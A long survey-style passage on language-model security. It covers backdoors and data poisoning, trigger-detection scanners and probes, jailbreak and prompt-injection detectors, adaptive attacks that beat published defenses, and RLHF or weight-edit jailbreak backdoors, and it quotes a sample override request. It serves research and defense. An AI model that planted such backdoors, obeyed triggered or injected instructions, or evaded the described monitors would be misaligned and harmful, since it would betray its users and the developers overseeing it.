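| Model size, in parameters | Attack success after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Reinforced backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
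| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor worked 100% of the time before the developer fine-tuned the model, so fine-tuning removed most of it. That is more encouraging than the results in *Sleeper Agents*, but the results for the reinforced backdoor show that a determined supplier can prepare for fine-tuning. The supplier needed to know only what kind of work the developer wanted and which agent software the developer used. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one or two points is not meaningful.

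These backdoors sometimes reduced the model's ordinary abilities. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software repair tasks, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7% before the developer trained it. A developer who compared the two scores would have had good reason to reject the model. The smaller models solved none of the tasks when clean, so this test could not show whether a backdoor had made them worse.

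### What 250 documents can do

An outsider controls far less than a supplier, and until recently researchers measured outsiders' power as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than the percentage. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The amount of clean data grew in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

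Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The planted behavior was to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by the rise in the text's perplexity, or improbability, and judged that a rise above 50 meant noticeable degradation. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents failed. For the largest model, which saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, the poisoned share of the training tokens was only

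$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20 \times 13 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%,$$

where 1,680 is the average length of a poisoned document in tokens.

Gibberish is convenient to measure because a model can show it without any training as an assistant. It could make a product unusable for people who happen to use the trigger, but that is far from making an email assistant vouch for fraud. Souly and colleagues also tested two other behaviors. They planted a switch from English to German by resuming the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model. They also made models obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and, through OpenAI's public service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both cases, the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered most. For Llama, this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

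The evidence that the pattern extends to a harmful behavior comes only from fine-tuning. The figure of 250 documents comes from a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, so it doesn't establish how many would be needed for insecure code or data theft. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. They state that they didn't demonstrate an attack from start to finish. A survey that writes "250 documents can backdoor any model" omits that the backdoor only produced gibberish, that the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and that the effect of later training wasn't tested.

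The fine-tuning experiments also matter to providers that let customers tune their models. The tuned Llama model largely kept refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so a provider that only reran its refusal tests could easily approve a model like it.

### Getting poison into the data

Public comment sections are one way for an outsider to reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attempt on a random web page would succeed. They simulated the attack on saved pages, without posting on real websites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those got past the filters that remove low-quality pages:

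$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%.$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000, which is feasible with automated posting. But the comparison with Souly and colleagues' result is loose, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment. Some companies also have a model rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but kept roughly two-thirds of planted claims.

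A separate experiment tested planted claims by adding text that favored one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. There was no trigger, so this was data poisoning without a backdoor. When the poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favored brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, the gap was 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, which is reassuring, but a backdoor that waits for a trigger may not fade similarly.

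### Filters, provenance and signatures

Filtering by content relies on poisoned examples looking odd. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones from a set of math problems. Most configurations found none of the poison. The best scored 0.378 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 when a filter flags every bad example and nothing else. The poisoned examples read like normal questions and answers on the subject. The researchers even gave the filters a slight advantage by setting them to flag 2% of the data, about the true share of poison.

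Defenses can use provenance, the record of where text came from, instead of judging the wording. Graf and colleagues suggest that companies handle comments separately from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page over time to spot new additions. They did not test these proposals. Website owners can help by requiring logins and limiting how fast people post. None of this stops a supplier, who chooses the data and may never show it to anyone.

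A digital signature on a model's weights lets a developer check that the file they downloaded is the one the supplier released. The signature is still valid if the supplier planted a backdoor or trained on data that an outsider had poisoned. Malware scanners also have a limited role, because they look for malicious code in a model's files, while behavior that the model has learned is stored only as numbers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes this distinction.

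A signature on the weights also does not cover the rest of the system. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that a dormant instruction in an agent's saved memory or in a plug-in can act much like a backdoor, even when the weights are clean. Replacing the model would not remove that instruction.

### Searching for the trigger

A developer who suspects a model can try to recover its trigger. The amount the developer must already know varies a great deal between methods. The least demanding is Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior, and it works in three steps:

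1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to recite their training examples, especially the poisoned ones.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output, which become the candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the prompt, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its answer differs sharply from the normal one.

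The first of these signs comes from the model's attention, the numbers that show how strongly each token draws on the others. The score is

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij},$$

where the candidate $x$ takes up the first $X$ of $N$ tokens and the prompt $p$ takes up the rest, $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and $\beta$ is a weight. A low score means that the prompt tokens barely draw on the candidate, as happens with a real trigger.

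Matsuoka reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarms on 13 about a quarter of the time, and it would raise many when used on a large public collection. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply and has more trouble with varied output such as insecure code. The scanner also can't examine a model that is available only through a company's servers.

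The scanner's first step may fail for some backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts it produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner, and the relevant text did stand out when the researchers compared the model's activations with those of a reference model. But a developer may not have a suitable reference model.

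Other researchers assume the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. The benchmark *ToxScreen* (2026) has about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters and gives the defender the attacker's objective, such as making the model approve unsafe content. This assumption is reasonable for an email company, which can easily list the failures that would hurt it most, though it will miss some. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the planted behavior and looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

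*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) considers a defender who downloads a model from a public repository and can only type prompts and read replies. This understates the defender's access, since they have the model's files and could scan them, but many people would probably only prompt the model.

### Reading the model's activations

A backdoor may also be detectable in a model's activations when the trigger appears. After *Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected backdoor activity in the same kind of model with linear probes, which Cunningham and colleagues later used against jailbreaks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probe scores the activations for the last token of the input, and the score separates inputs likely to set off the backdoor from the rest. MacDiarmid's team could train the probe without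 examples of the trigger or the harmful behavior.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. Both accounts can be right, because a defender can build the probe without a trigger, but the probe scores only the input it receives and so can't detect the backdoor until someone sends the trigger. It could therefore monitor a product in use and stop a bad answer, but it can't show before purchase that a model has no backdoor.

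Many results depend on more prior knowledge of the backdoor. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the probes learn from examples already labeled as clean or triggered. *LLM Forensics* (2026) detects triggers from internal features of Gaperon, a family of models whose makers planted harmless triggers that change the language of the output. The researchers knew those triggers, so the study helps explain how backdoors work but doesn't show that a defender could find an unknown one.

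An activation monitor that checks for signs of the harmful result might also miss a backdoor whose signal takes a different form inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a Gaperon model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Probes for language still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the model had already processed the trigger and was carrying its signal in a form the probes did not measure.

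A developer who can't see a model's activations can still use *ConfGuard* (2025), which needs only the probability that the model gave to each word it chose. A customer could use it to check a provider, or a provider could run it for its users. Like Microsoft's scanner, it should work best when the backdoor produces a fixed reply, because insecure code that varies between requests gives a much weaker signal.

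### Jailbreak tests and content filters

Companies often test a model by having people or programs attack it with jailbreak prompts, a practice called red-teaming. These tests reveal little about backdoors, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that corrects users who name the wrong capital of Peru, unless the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with them. A tester could try every known persona and pretext without typing those words. Even a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers.

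Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor, which makes guessing somewhat easier. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Other models were harder to trigger. The tester would also have to recognize the backdoor's output, and login code with a subtle security hole looks like a good answer.

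Finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor, and searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead. A tester who has a clean version of the same model should try the prompt on both. If both misbehave, the prompt is probably an ordinary jailbreak.

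Filtering outside content as it arrives fails for a related reason. A prompt injection contains the attacker's instruction, which a filter can look for. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the code file contained only a short comment about a test mode, and the instruction to send the credentials was in the weights, so a filter that searches for commands would find none. A trigger such as the year may also come from the application itself rather than from outside content. Once somebody discovers the trigger, the developer can block it, but near variations might still work, and the flaw remains until the developer replaces the model or successfully retrains it.

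Limits on what an agent can do still help in that case. An agent that cannot contact outside addresses could not send the credentials, even if it had learned to do so in training. But these limits would not stop a backdoored email assistant from telling its user that a phishing message is safe, because that requires no tools.

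## Testing whether results carry over from one attack to another

A single score for two kinds of attack can mislead. In an invented example, a security company tests a detector on 900 jailbreaks and 100 indirect prompt injections. The detector catches 95% of the jailbreaks and 20% of the injections, or 855 + 20 = 875 of the 1,000 attacks, and the company advertises a detection rate of 87.5%.

An email company buys the detector, but nine in ten of the attacks on its assistant are injections. If $w$ is the share of jailbreaks among the attacks, and $r_J$ and $r_I$ are the detection rates for jailbreaks and injections, the pooled rate is

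$$r = w\,r_J + (1-w)\,r_I.$$

With $w = 0.1$, this gives $0.1 \times 95\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 27.5\%$. The detector catches the same share of each kind of attack as it did in the test, but the mix of attacks has changed. A rival product that caught 80% of both kinds would have scored lower in the test but caught almost three times as many attacks on the assistant. The buyer could have worked this out before paying if the test had reported separate rates for jailbreaks and injections.

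### Jailbreak methods turned on agents

Several of the best-known methods for generating attacks automatically were developed to jailbreak chatbots. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts two of them to indirect prompt injection and tests them on agents in the AgentDojo test suite. GCG needs the model's internals, while TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), an extension of PAIR, needs only the model's replies. In TAP, one language model writes several versions of an attack, another scores the target's response to each, and the search keeps the most promising versions and varies them further.

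Both GCG and TAP needed changes to work for prompt injection. In a jailbreak, GCG looks for a string that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. An injection against an agent has to produce a tool call with the right details, such as the recipient of an email. The researchers aimed GCG at a sentence in which the agent announces the action, because this worked better than aiming it at the exact code of the call. In TAP, the model that writes the attacks has safety training of its own, so it sometimes refused and sometimes wrote injections that included a warning not to trust them. Presenting the work as a security assessment reduced the refusals.

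Hofer and colleagues tested 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. A single-task attack is tailored to one combination, while a universal attack uses the same wording for many.

| Method | Attack success on Qwen3-4B, a small open model | Attack success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | Below 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Below 1% |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
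| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

The GCG strings in the last column came from small open models, because OpenAI does not release the internals that GCG needs.

Jailbreak papers often report success rates above 80% for these methods. Hofer and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty, since an agent has to call a particular tool with precise details, whereas a jailbroken chatbot only has to write something. That is plausible, but they didn't run jailbreaks on the same models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap.

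The scoring may also explain some of it. On Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% of the attacks that TAP's scoring model marked as successful passed AgentDojo's check. The scoring model missed no real successes, so a study that relied on it would have reported nearly twice the true success rate. Jailbreak studies often use a language model or classifier as the judge, because a program can't easily check whether an answer is harmful.

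GCG's disadvantage had a different cause. In two of AgentDojo's four applications, the researchers replaced its calculations, which use the model's internals, with random changes to the string. It did about as well, succeeding roughly 33% of the time against 25% with the calculations, so access to a model's internals seems to have helped very little here. The strings also rarely worked outside the family of models that produced them. Strings that worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

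The wording that worked also depended on the target model. Qwen3-4B often followed text that imitated an urgent system message. GPT-5 mostly ignored such text. The injections that succeeded against it presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required, or as a normal part of a document, such as the payment details on a bill. A detector trained to spot personas and refusal tricks would be unlikely to flag such a bill.

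GPT-5 also often asked for more details before acting, which usually stopped the injection because the attacker wasn't there to answer. Asking would help much less against a jailbreak, where the attacker is the user and can reply. So even within one model, a behavior that protects against injections may not protect against jailbreaks.

### Prompt Guard's changing labels

Defenders have the same problem with detectors. Prompt Guard is a small classifier that Meta publishes for screening the text that goes into a language model. The first version sorted text into "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak". Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the card that came with it, defines the two attacks much as Willison does, but the labels work differently:

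| | "Injection" label | "Jailbreak" label |
|---|---|---|
| General definition of the attack | Input that exploits the joining of untrusted data with a model's other input | Instructions meant to override a model's safety features |
| What the label covers | Commands that look out of place | Explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training |
| Example | A request to recommend one product over all others | A request to ignore earlier instructions and reveal the system prompt |
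| Suggested use | Text from third parties | Messages from users, and text from third parties too |

Willison would call the jailbreak example an injection, because it attacks the developer's instructions. The classifier's labels describe how blatant the text is. That suits a filter, since users need some freedom in what they ask for, while a web page has little reason to contain instructions to a model. Meta notes that injections often use jailbreak techniques and that the classifier then labels them "jailbreak". An email company that counted its "jailbreak" flags would therefore count injections in strangers' emails along with its own users' attempts.

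Version 2 came out in 2025 with only two labels, "benign" and "malicious". Meta writes in *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* that it dropped the injection label because the objective was "too broad to be useful". Text now counts as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it asks for anything harmful. By that wording, the request to recommend a product and a jailbreak that hides a forbidden question in the plot of a novel could both pass as benign.

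*Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's documentation for the new models, still defines jailbreaks and prompt injections separately and describes the models as detecting both. Its sample code stores an attack in a variable named `injected_text` and then prints its "Jailbreak Score". A survey writer who copied the name of the score into a table would omit the product's use against prompt injection.

### The same detector at different thresholds

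Prompt Guard's published results show why a detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. The classifier scores each text and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. The *area under the curve* (AUC), a common summary that doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text.

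| Version and test | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, unfamiliar jailbreaks, 2024 test | 97.5% | 3.9% | 0.975 |
| Version 1, indirect injections, 2024 test | 71.4% | 1.0% | 0.966 |
| Version 1, unfamiliar jailbreaks, later private test | 21.2% | 1% | 0.987 |
| Version 2 (larger model), same private test | 97.5% | 1% | 0.998 |

In the first two rows, version 1 caught a much larger share of jailbreaks than of injections, but the gap may be due as much to the threshold as to the kind of attack. Version 1 also flagged about four times as many harmless texts in the jailbreak test, and the AUCs are almost equal.

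The third row is more surprising, because the same detector caught only 21.2% of a newer set of jailbreaks when Meta limited false alarms to 1%, even though its AUC was higher than before. A survey could accurately quote either 97.5% or 21.2% as version 1's detection rate for unfamiliar jailbreaks.

Even a 1% false positive rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose the email company's assistant reads 10,000 messages a day and ten of them contain injections. At version 1's rates for indirect injection, the detector would flag about seven of those ten, along with roughly 100 harmless messages.

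Meta also tested both versions in AgentDojo, where version 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks and version 1 prevented 67.6%. With either version, the agent lost 3% of its ordinary work. These figures can't be compared directly with the jailbreak figures in the table, which measure texts flagged and false alarms rather than attacks prevented and tasks lost.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) focus mainly on the difference between ranking attacks well and blocking them in practice. They compared simple detectors based on word use, larger neural classifiers, and a score for signs of manipulation such as imitating a system prompt. No detector was best on every test. The neural classifiers did best on examples like their training data and on the main set of unfamiliar examples, but a word-based detector remained competitive on a test with harmless prompts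 that resemble attacks. The manipulation score gave small gains in some settings.

Despite its title, the paper's formal problem puts injections and jailbreaks in a single "adversarial" class. Some of the differences between its settings could therefore come from different mixes of attacks, as in the invented example. Buyers can still follow its advice to test detectors on text like their own and at a false-alarm rate they can accept.

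### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests whether published defenses hold up against *adaptive* attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they have to beat. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues object that most researchers test a defense on a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a generic automated method that ignores how the defense works.

Nasr and colleagues ran four kinds of attack that all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidates, scores the results, selects the best and uses them to write the next round. They used GCG, a language model that they trained through reinforcement learning to write better attacks, a search in which a model rewrites earlier attempts, and a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

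The paper's title mentions both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but only two of the 12 defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. RPO adds a computed prompt that is meant to block harmful requests, and Circuit Breakers trains the model against harmful behavior. In both tests, the attacker was the user, who wanted harmful answers to requests from a standard list called HarmBench. The other ten defenses were tested against injections, eight of them in AgentDojo, where the victim is the agent's user. In the remaining two tests, the attacker only had to make a model print a chosen phrase or do the wrong text-sorting task.

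The attacks succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time against the two jailbreak defenses, and more than 90% of the time against most of the injection defenses. PIGuard, a detector, did best, but the automated attack still beat it 71% of the time.

StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions in outside text, had done well in earlier tests. The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. Their search attack beat Meta SecAlign 96% of the time, whereas Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

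An attack can succeed more often when it is designed with knowledge of the defense, as tests of a defense called MELON show. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection, because the second run didn't include the user's task. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without using any information about how the defense works. With full details of the defense, the search found injections that told the model to ignore them if it was only summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%.

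These results show that a defense can fail, but not how often a particular attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a powerful attacker. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the automated search received each detector's confidence score. A stranger who sends one email to a company's assistant sees none of this, although a stranger with a copy of an open detector could practice on it first. Success also depends on which adaptive attack is used. On a selected group of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together broke every case.

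The 12 rates also don't form a ranking. Nasr and colleagues warn that they aren't necessarily comparable across defenses, because each test followed the setup of the original paper. The evidence about jailbreaks comes from only two defenses, neither of which resembles the Constitutional Classifiers, and the ten injection defenses don't include CaMeL. A survey could fairly report that fixed attacks made both kinds of defense look far stronger than they were, but not that adaptive attacks beat 90% of all defenses.

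### Jailbreak results under the name of injection

*Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (Pathade, 2025) is a good paper for practicing how to check what a test measured, because its subtitle describes it as an evaluation of both "Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Vulnerabilities". It reports attack success rates of 87.2% on GPT-4, 82.5% on Claude 2, 71.3% on Mistral 7B and 69.4% on Vicuna. Pathade measured these rates with more than 1,400 prompts gathered from public jailbreak collections, Reddit and Discord forums, and academic datasets including JailbreakBench.

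Pathade counts an attack as a success if the model's output violates its intended guardrails. He sends the prompts directly to the models and describes no web pages, emails or tools through which a third party could reach a user. His examples of content include political campaigning, erotic role-play and malicious code. By the definitions of Willison and of Damianakis and Psounis, this is almost entirely a test of jailbreaks. A few of the prompts may also override a developer's instructions, but he does not count these separately.

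In the results section, Pathade nevertheless calls the prompts "prompt injections" and reports, for example, that those using role-play succeeded 89.6% of the time. Pathade concludes that safety mechanisms are weak against prompt injection, "especially indirect or obfuscated attacks". The test included obfuscated prompts, which succeeded 76.2% of the time, but it did not include indirect injection.

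His recommendations have the same problem. One is Signed-Prompt, which marks instructions from authorized users so that a model can distinguish them from other people's. That could help the email assistant, but it wouldn't help against a jailbreak, where the authorized user is the attacker.

Akinrele and Gowda, citing the same collection a year later, call it "jailbreak prompts", which is the better label. Someone going only by the original paper's title could easily list its 87.2% as a prompt injection result, beside the 4.7% that TAP achieved against GPT-5. The difference would look like great progress in resisting injection, but the 87.2% comes from people seeking forbidden answers from an older model.

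### Benchmarks that state their scope

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, are much clearer about what they tested. In this benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, the attacker is a user who can send a single text prompt and see the reply, with no access to the model's internals or system prompt. The attacker's goal is an answer that breaks a published safety standard in one of 11 categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. Their stated exclusions include longer conversations, agents that use tools, attempts to extract a system prompt, and data poisoning, so they also place AgentDojo outside their scope.

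They also measure each system twice, once with plain harmful requests and once with the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. The *resilience gap* is the difference in safe answers:

$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}},$$

where NVR is the share of answers that don't violate the standard. Across eight open models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Without the first figure, a reader might blame jailbreaks for all of the 18.65%, when more than half of that rate was there before anyone rewrote a prompt.

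The mean gap was about 21 points for the three models with no more than 31 billion parameters. If the overall average weights all eight systems equally, the five larger ones must average close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that a model may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, or fail to understand the rewritten request. They also found that their automatic judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

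The benchmark uses known techniques and doesn't adapt them to each system, so its rates measure resistance to familiar jailbreaks. MLCommons keeps the exact attacks private so that developers can't train against them, but this also means most readers can't re-sort the prompts as they can with a public collection. The paper's clear statement of scope partly makes up for this. For instance, the paper discusses instruction override, which also appears in injections, but in this benchmark the user writes the override to get forbidden content.

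Developers can make the same distinction in a *system card*, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. According to Akinrele and Gowda, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 discusses protections for user inputs, tool interactions and final outputs, and covers prompt injection in browsing, coding and tool use. A reader is unlikely to confuse a result about an injection in a web page with one about a user who wants a phishing email.

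### What to state beside a success rate

Before a survey compares two success rates, it should state the attacker, the victim, the attacker's access, the goal, the false-alarm rate and whether the attack was adaptive for each. Naming the attacker and victim distinguishes a user seeking forbidden content from a third party trying to get that user's email. Access should include how many attempts the attacker gets. For example, Universal TAP succeeded against GPT-5 in 4.7% of runs, but when the researchers repeated the attack from scratch four times, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task combinations.

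Access matters even more for backdoors. The ordinary backdoor that Zhan and colleagues planted in coding agents worked 100% of the time before any further training, but that rate assumes the attacker has already altered the model. It is not comparable to the success rate of an email attack on an unaltered model.

The description of the goal should include exactly what the researchers counted and who or what did the counting, because an answer that a language model judges harmful, a printed phrase and a completed bank transfer are very different outcomes. The false-alarm rate should come with a description of the harmless texts the researchers used. For a defense without a detector, the ordinary tasks that the defense prevents can replace this rate. Any use of "adaptive" should make clear whether the attacker knew how the defense worked or only adjusted to the replies.

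| Result | Attacker and victim | Access | What counted | False alarms | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathade: 87.2% on GPT-4 | User, nobody named | Prompts | An answer that breaks the model's guardrails | No detector in this test | No, collected prompts |
| Maple and colleagues: 18.65% across eight models | User, nobody named | One prompt | An unsafe answer | No detector in this test | No, known techniques |
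| Hofer and colleagues: 45.2% on Qwen3-4B | Third party, the agent's user | Planted text, repeated tries | An unauthorized action | No detector in this test | To replies only, with no defense to beat |
| Nasr and colleagues: 96% against Meta SecAlign | Third party, the agent's user | Planted text, repeated tries | An unauthorized action | No detector in this test | Yes |
| Meta: version 1 of Prompt Guard misses 28.6% | Third party, nobody named | Planted text | An injection that the detector doesn't flag | 1.0% | No |

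The third and fourth rows look like the best match, since both involve a third party, AgentDojo and an unauthorized action. But the two studies attacked different models with different methods, so the figures of 45.2% for an undefended model and 96% for a defended one don't show that the defense made things worse.

Comparisons within one study are safer. TAP and GCG were tested on the same 80 combinations on Qwen3-4B, and the two versions of Prompt Guard were tested on the same jailbreaks at the same false-alarm rate, so a survey can compare each pair directly. Rates from different studies can still go in one table if each has its own row with these fields filled in, but the survey shouldn't average them.

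## Classifying attacks that fit more than one label

Some attacks have steps that belong to different categories, often with a different attacker at each step. For example, a user may get past a model's refusals with a secret word that someone else planted during training. A single label for this attack leaves out one of the two attackers. The six-field record used to re-sort Chowdhury and colleagues' survey still works for these attacks if the reader fills it in once for each step.

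### A secret word that switches off refusals

Providers often use human annotators to teach a model to refuse. An annotator writes a request, sees two replies and chooses the less harmful one. The provider uses these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores replies roughly as a person would, and then trains the language model to write replies that score well.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, consider a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word such as "SUDO" to each and chooses the more harmful reply. The annotator wants a reward model $r$ that prefers the harmless reply to an ordinary request $p$ but reverses its preference when the trigger $t$ follows:

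$$r(p, x_{\text{harmless}}) > r(p, x_{\text{harmful}}), \qquad r(p+t, x_{\text{harmless}}) < r(p+t, x_{\text{harmful}}).$$

If the language model learns the same pattern, anyone who knows the trigger word can add it to a harmful request and get an answer. Rando and Tramèr call this a universal jailbreak backdoor.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering existing human comparisons and training Llama 2 models on them. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons corrupted the reward model. On requests with the trigger, the smaller version ranked the harmless reply higher only 42.5% of the time, down from about 73%, while its accuracy on ordinary requests did not fall. Corrupting the final language model required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, which they think might be impractical. It probably took more because the annotator has less influence over the last stage of training, where the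 reward model scores the replies. A survey that gave 0.5% as the share needed for the jailbreak would understate it tenfold. A backdoor limited to one topic, murder, needed only 3%.

The attack also depends on how the provider collects its data. Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks the labels and that the provider reuses the annotators' requests in the last stage. They suggest having one annotator write the request and another rank the replies, so that one dishonest person can't do both. Searching the data for harmful requests wouldn't help, because this kind of data is supposed to contain them.

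The attack should be labeled a backdoor during training, when the annotator attacks the provider, and a jailbreak during use, when the attacker is any user who knows the trigger word. The victim during use is as hard to name as in any other jailbreak. An output classifier can still block harmful output at that stage.

Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, plant a similar backdoor without any training data. Their method, JailbreakEdit, changes one matrix of numbers inside a finished model. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ has to satisfy

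$$\hat{W}\tilde{k} = \tilde{v},$$

where $\tilde{k}$ is the internal signal that the trigger produces and $\tilde{v}$ is a signal that makes the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure". The method otherwise keeps the matrix's effects as close as possible to the original's. The edit took 15.64 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters and a few minutes on one with 13 billion.

The edited 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 followed 62.9% of harmful requests with the trigger and 10.9% without it, compared with 10.1% for the unedited model. The edit had a larger effect on Vicuna's behavior without the trigger, raising compliance from 39.5% to 47.5%. Chen, Zhang and Pei also tested a poisoned model that Rando and Tramèr had released. It complied about 89% of the time with the trigger, but fewer than 1% of its replies were longer than one sentence, so it was probably less useful to an attacker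 despite its higher compliance rate.

An attacker using JailbreakEdit needs the model's weights and then has to persuade developers to use the altered copy, by publishing it or selling access to it. Chen, Zhang and Pei acknowledge that needing the weights makes the method impractical against closed models such as GPT-4. Splitting the annotators' work would not prevent this attack. A signature from the original maker could expose an altered copy that someone passes off as the original, but not one that the attacker openly publishes as a modified version. A survey with a single row for "universal jailbreak backdoors" would therefore combine two attackers who call for different defenses.

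### A model trained to obey the stranger

A backdoor can also prepare a model for prompt injection. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who adds poisoned examples to a model's instruction-tuning data. Each example has an ordinary instruction followed by another harmless one between two copies of a trigger. The sample answer responds only to the instruction between the triggers, so the model learns to obey whatever appears there. The attacker later puts a malicious instruction between two triggers on a web page, and the model obeys it while working for an honest user.

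Chen and colleagues trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, 2% of which they had poisoned. They then trained the models further with StruQ or SecAlign to resist injection. In the main test, the injected text told the model to output a phishing address. Five ordinary injection methods succeeded at most 39.4% of the time against StruQ and 0.4% against SecAlign, while the backdoor attack succeeded at least 96.4% of the time against both. In another test, where the injected text asked for an advertisement, the backdoor attack succeeded only 50% of the time against one model trained with SecAlign.

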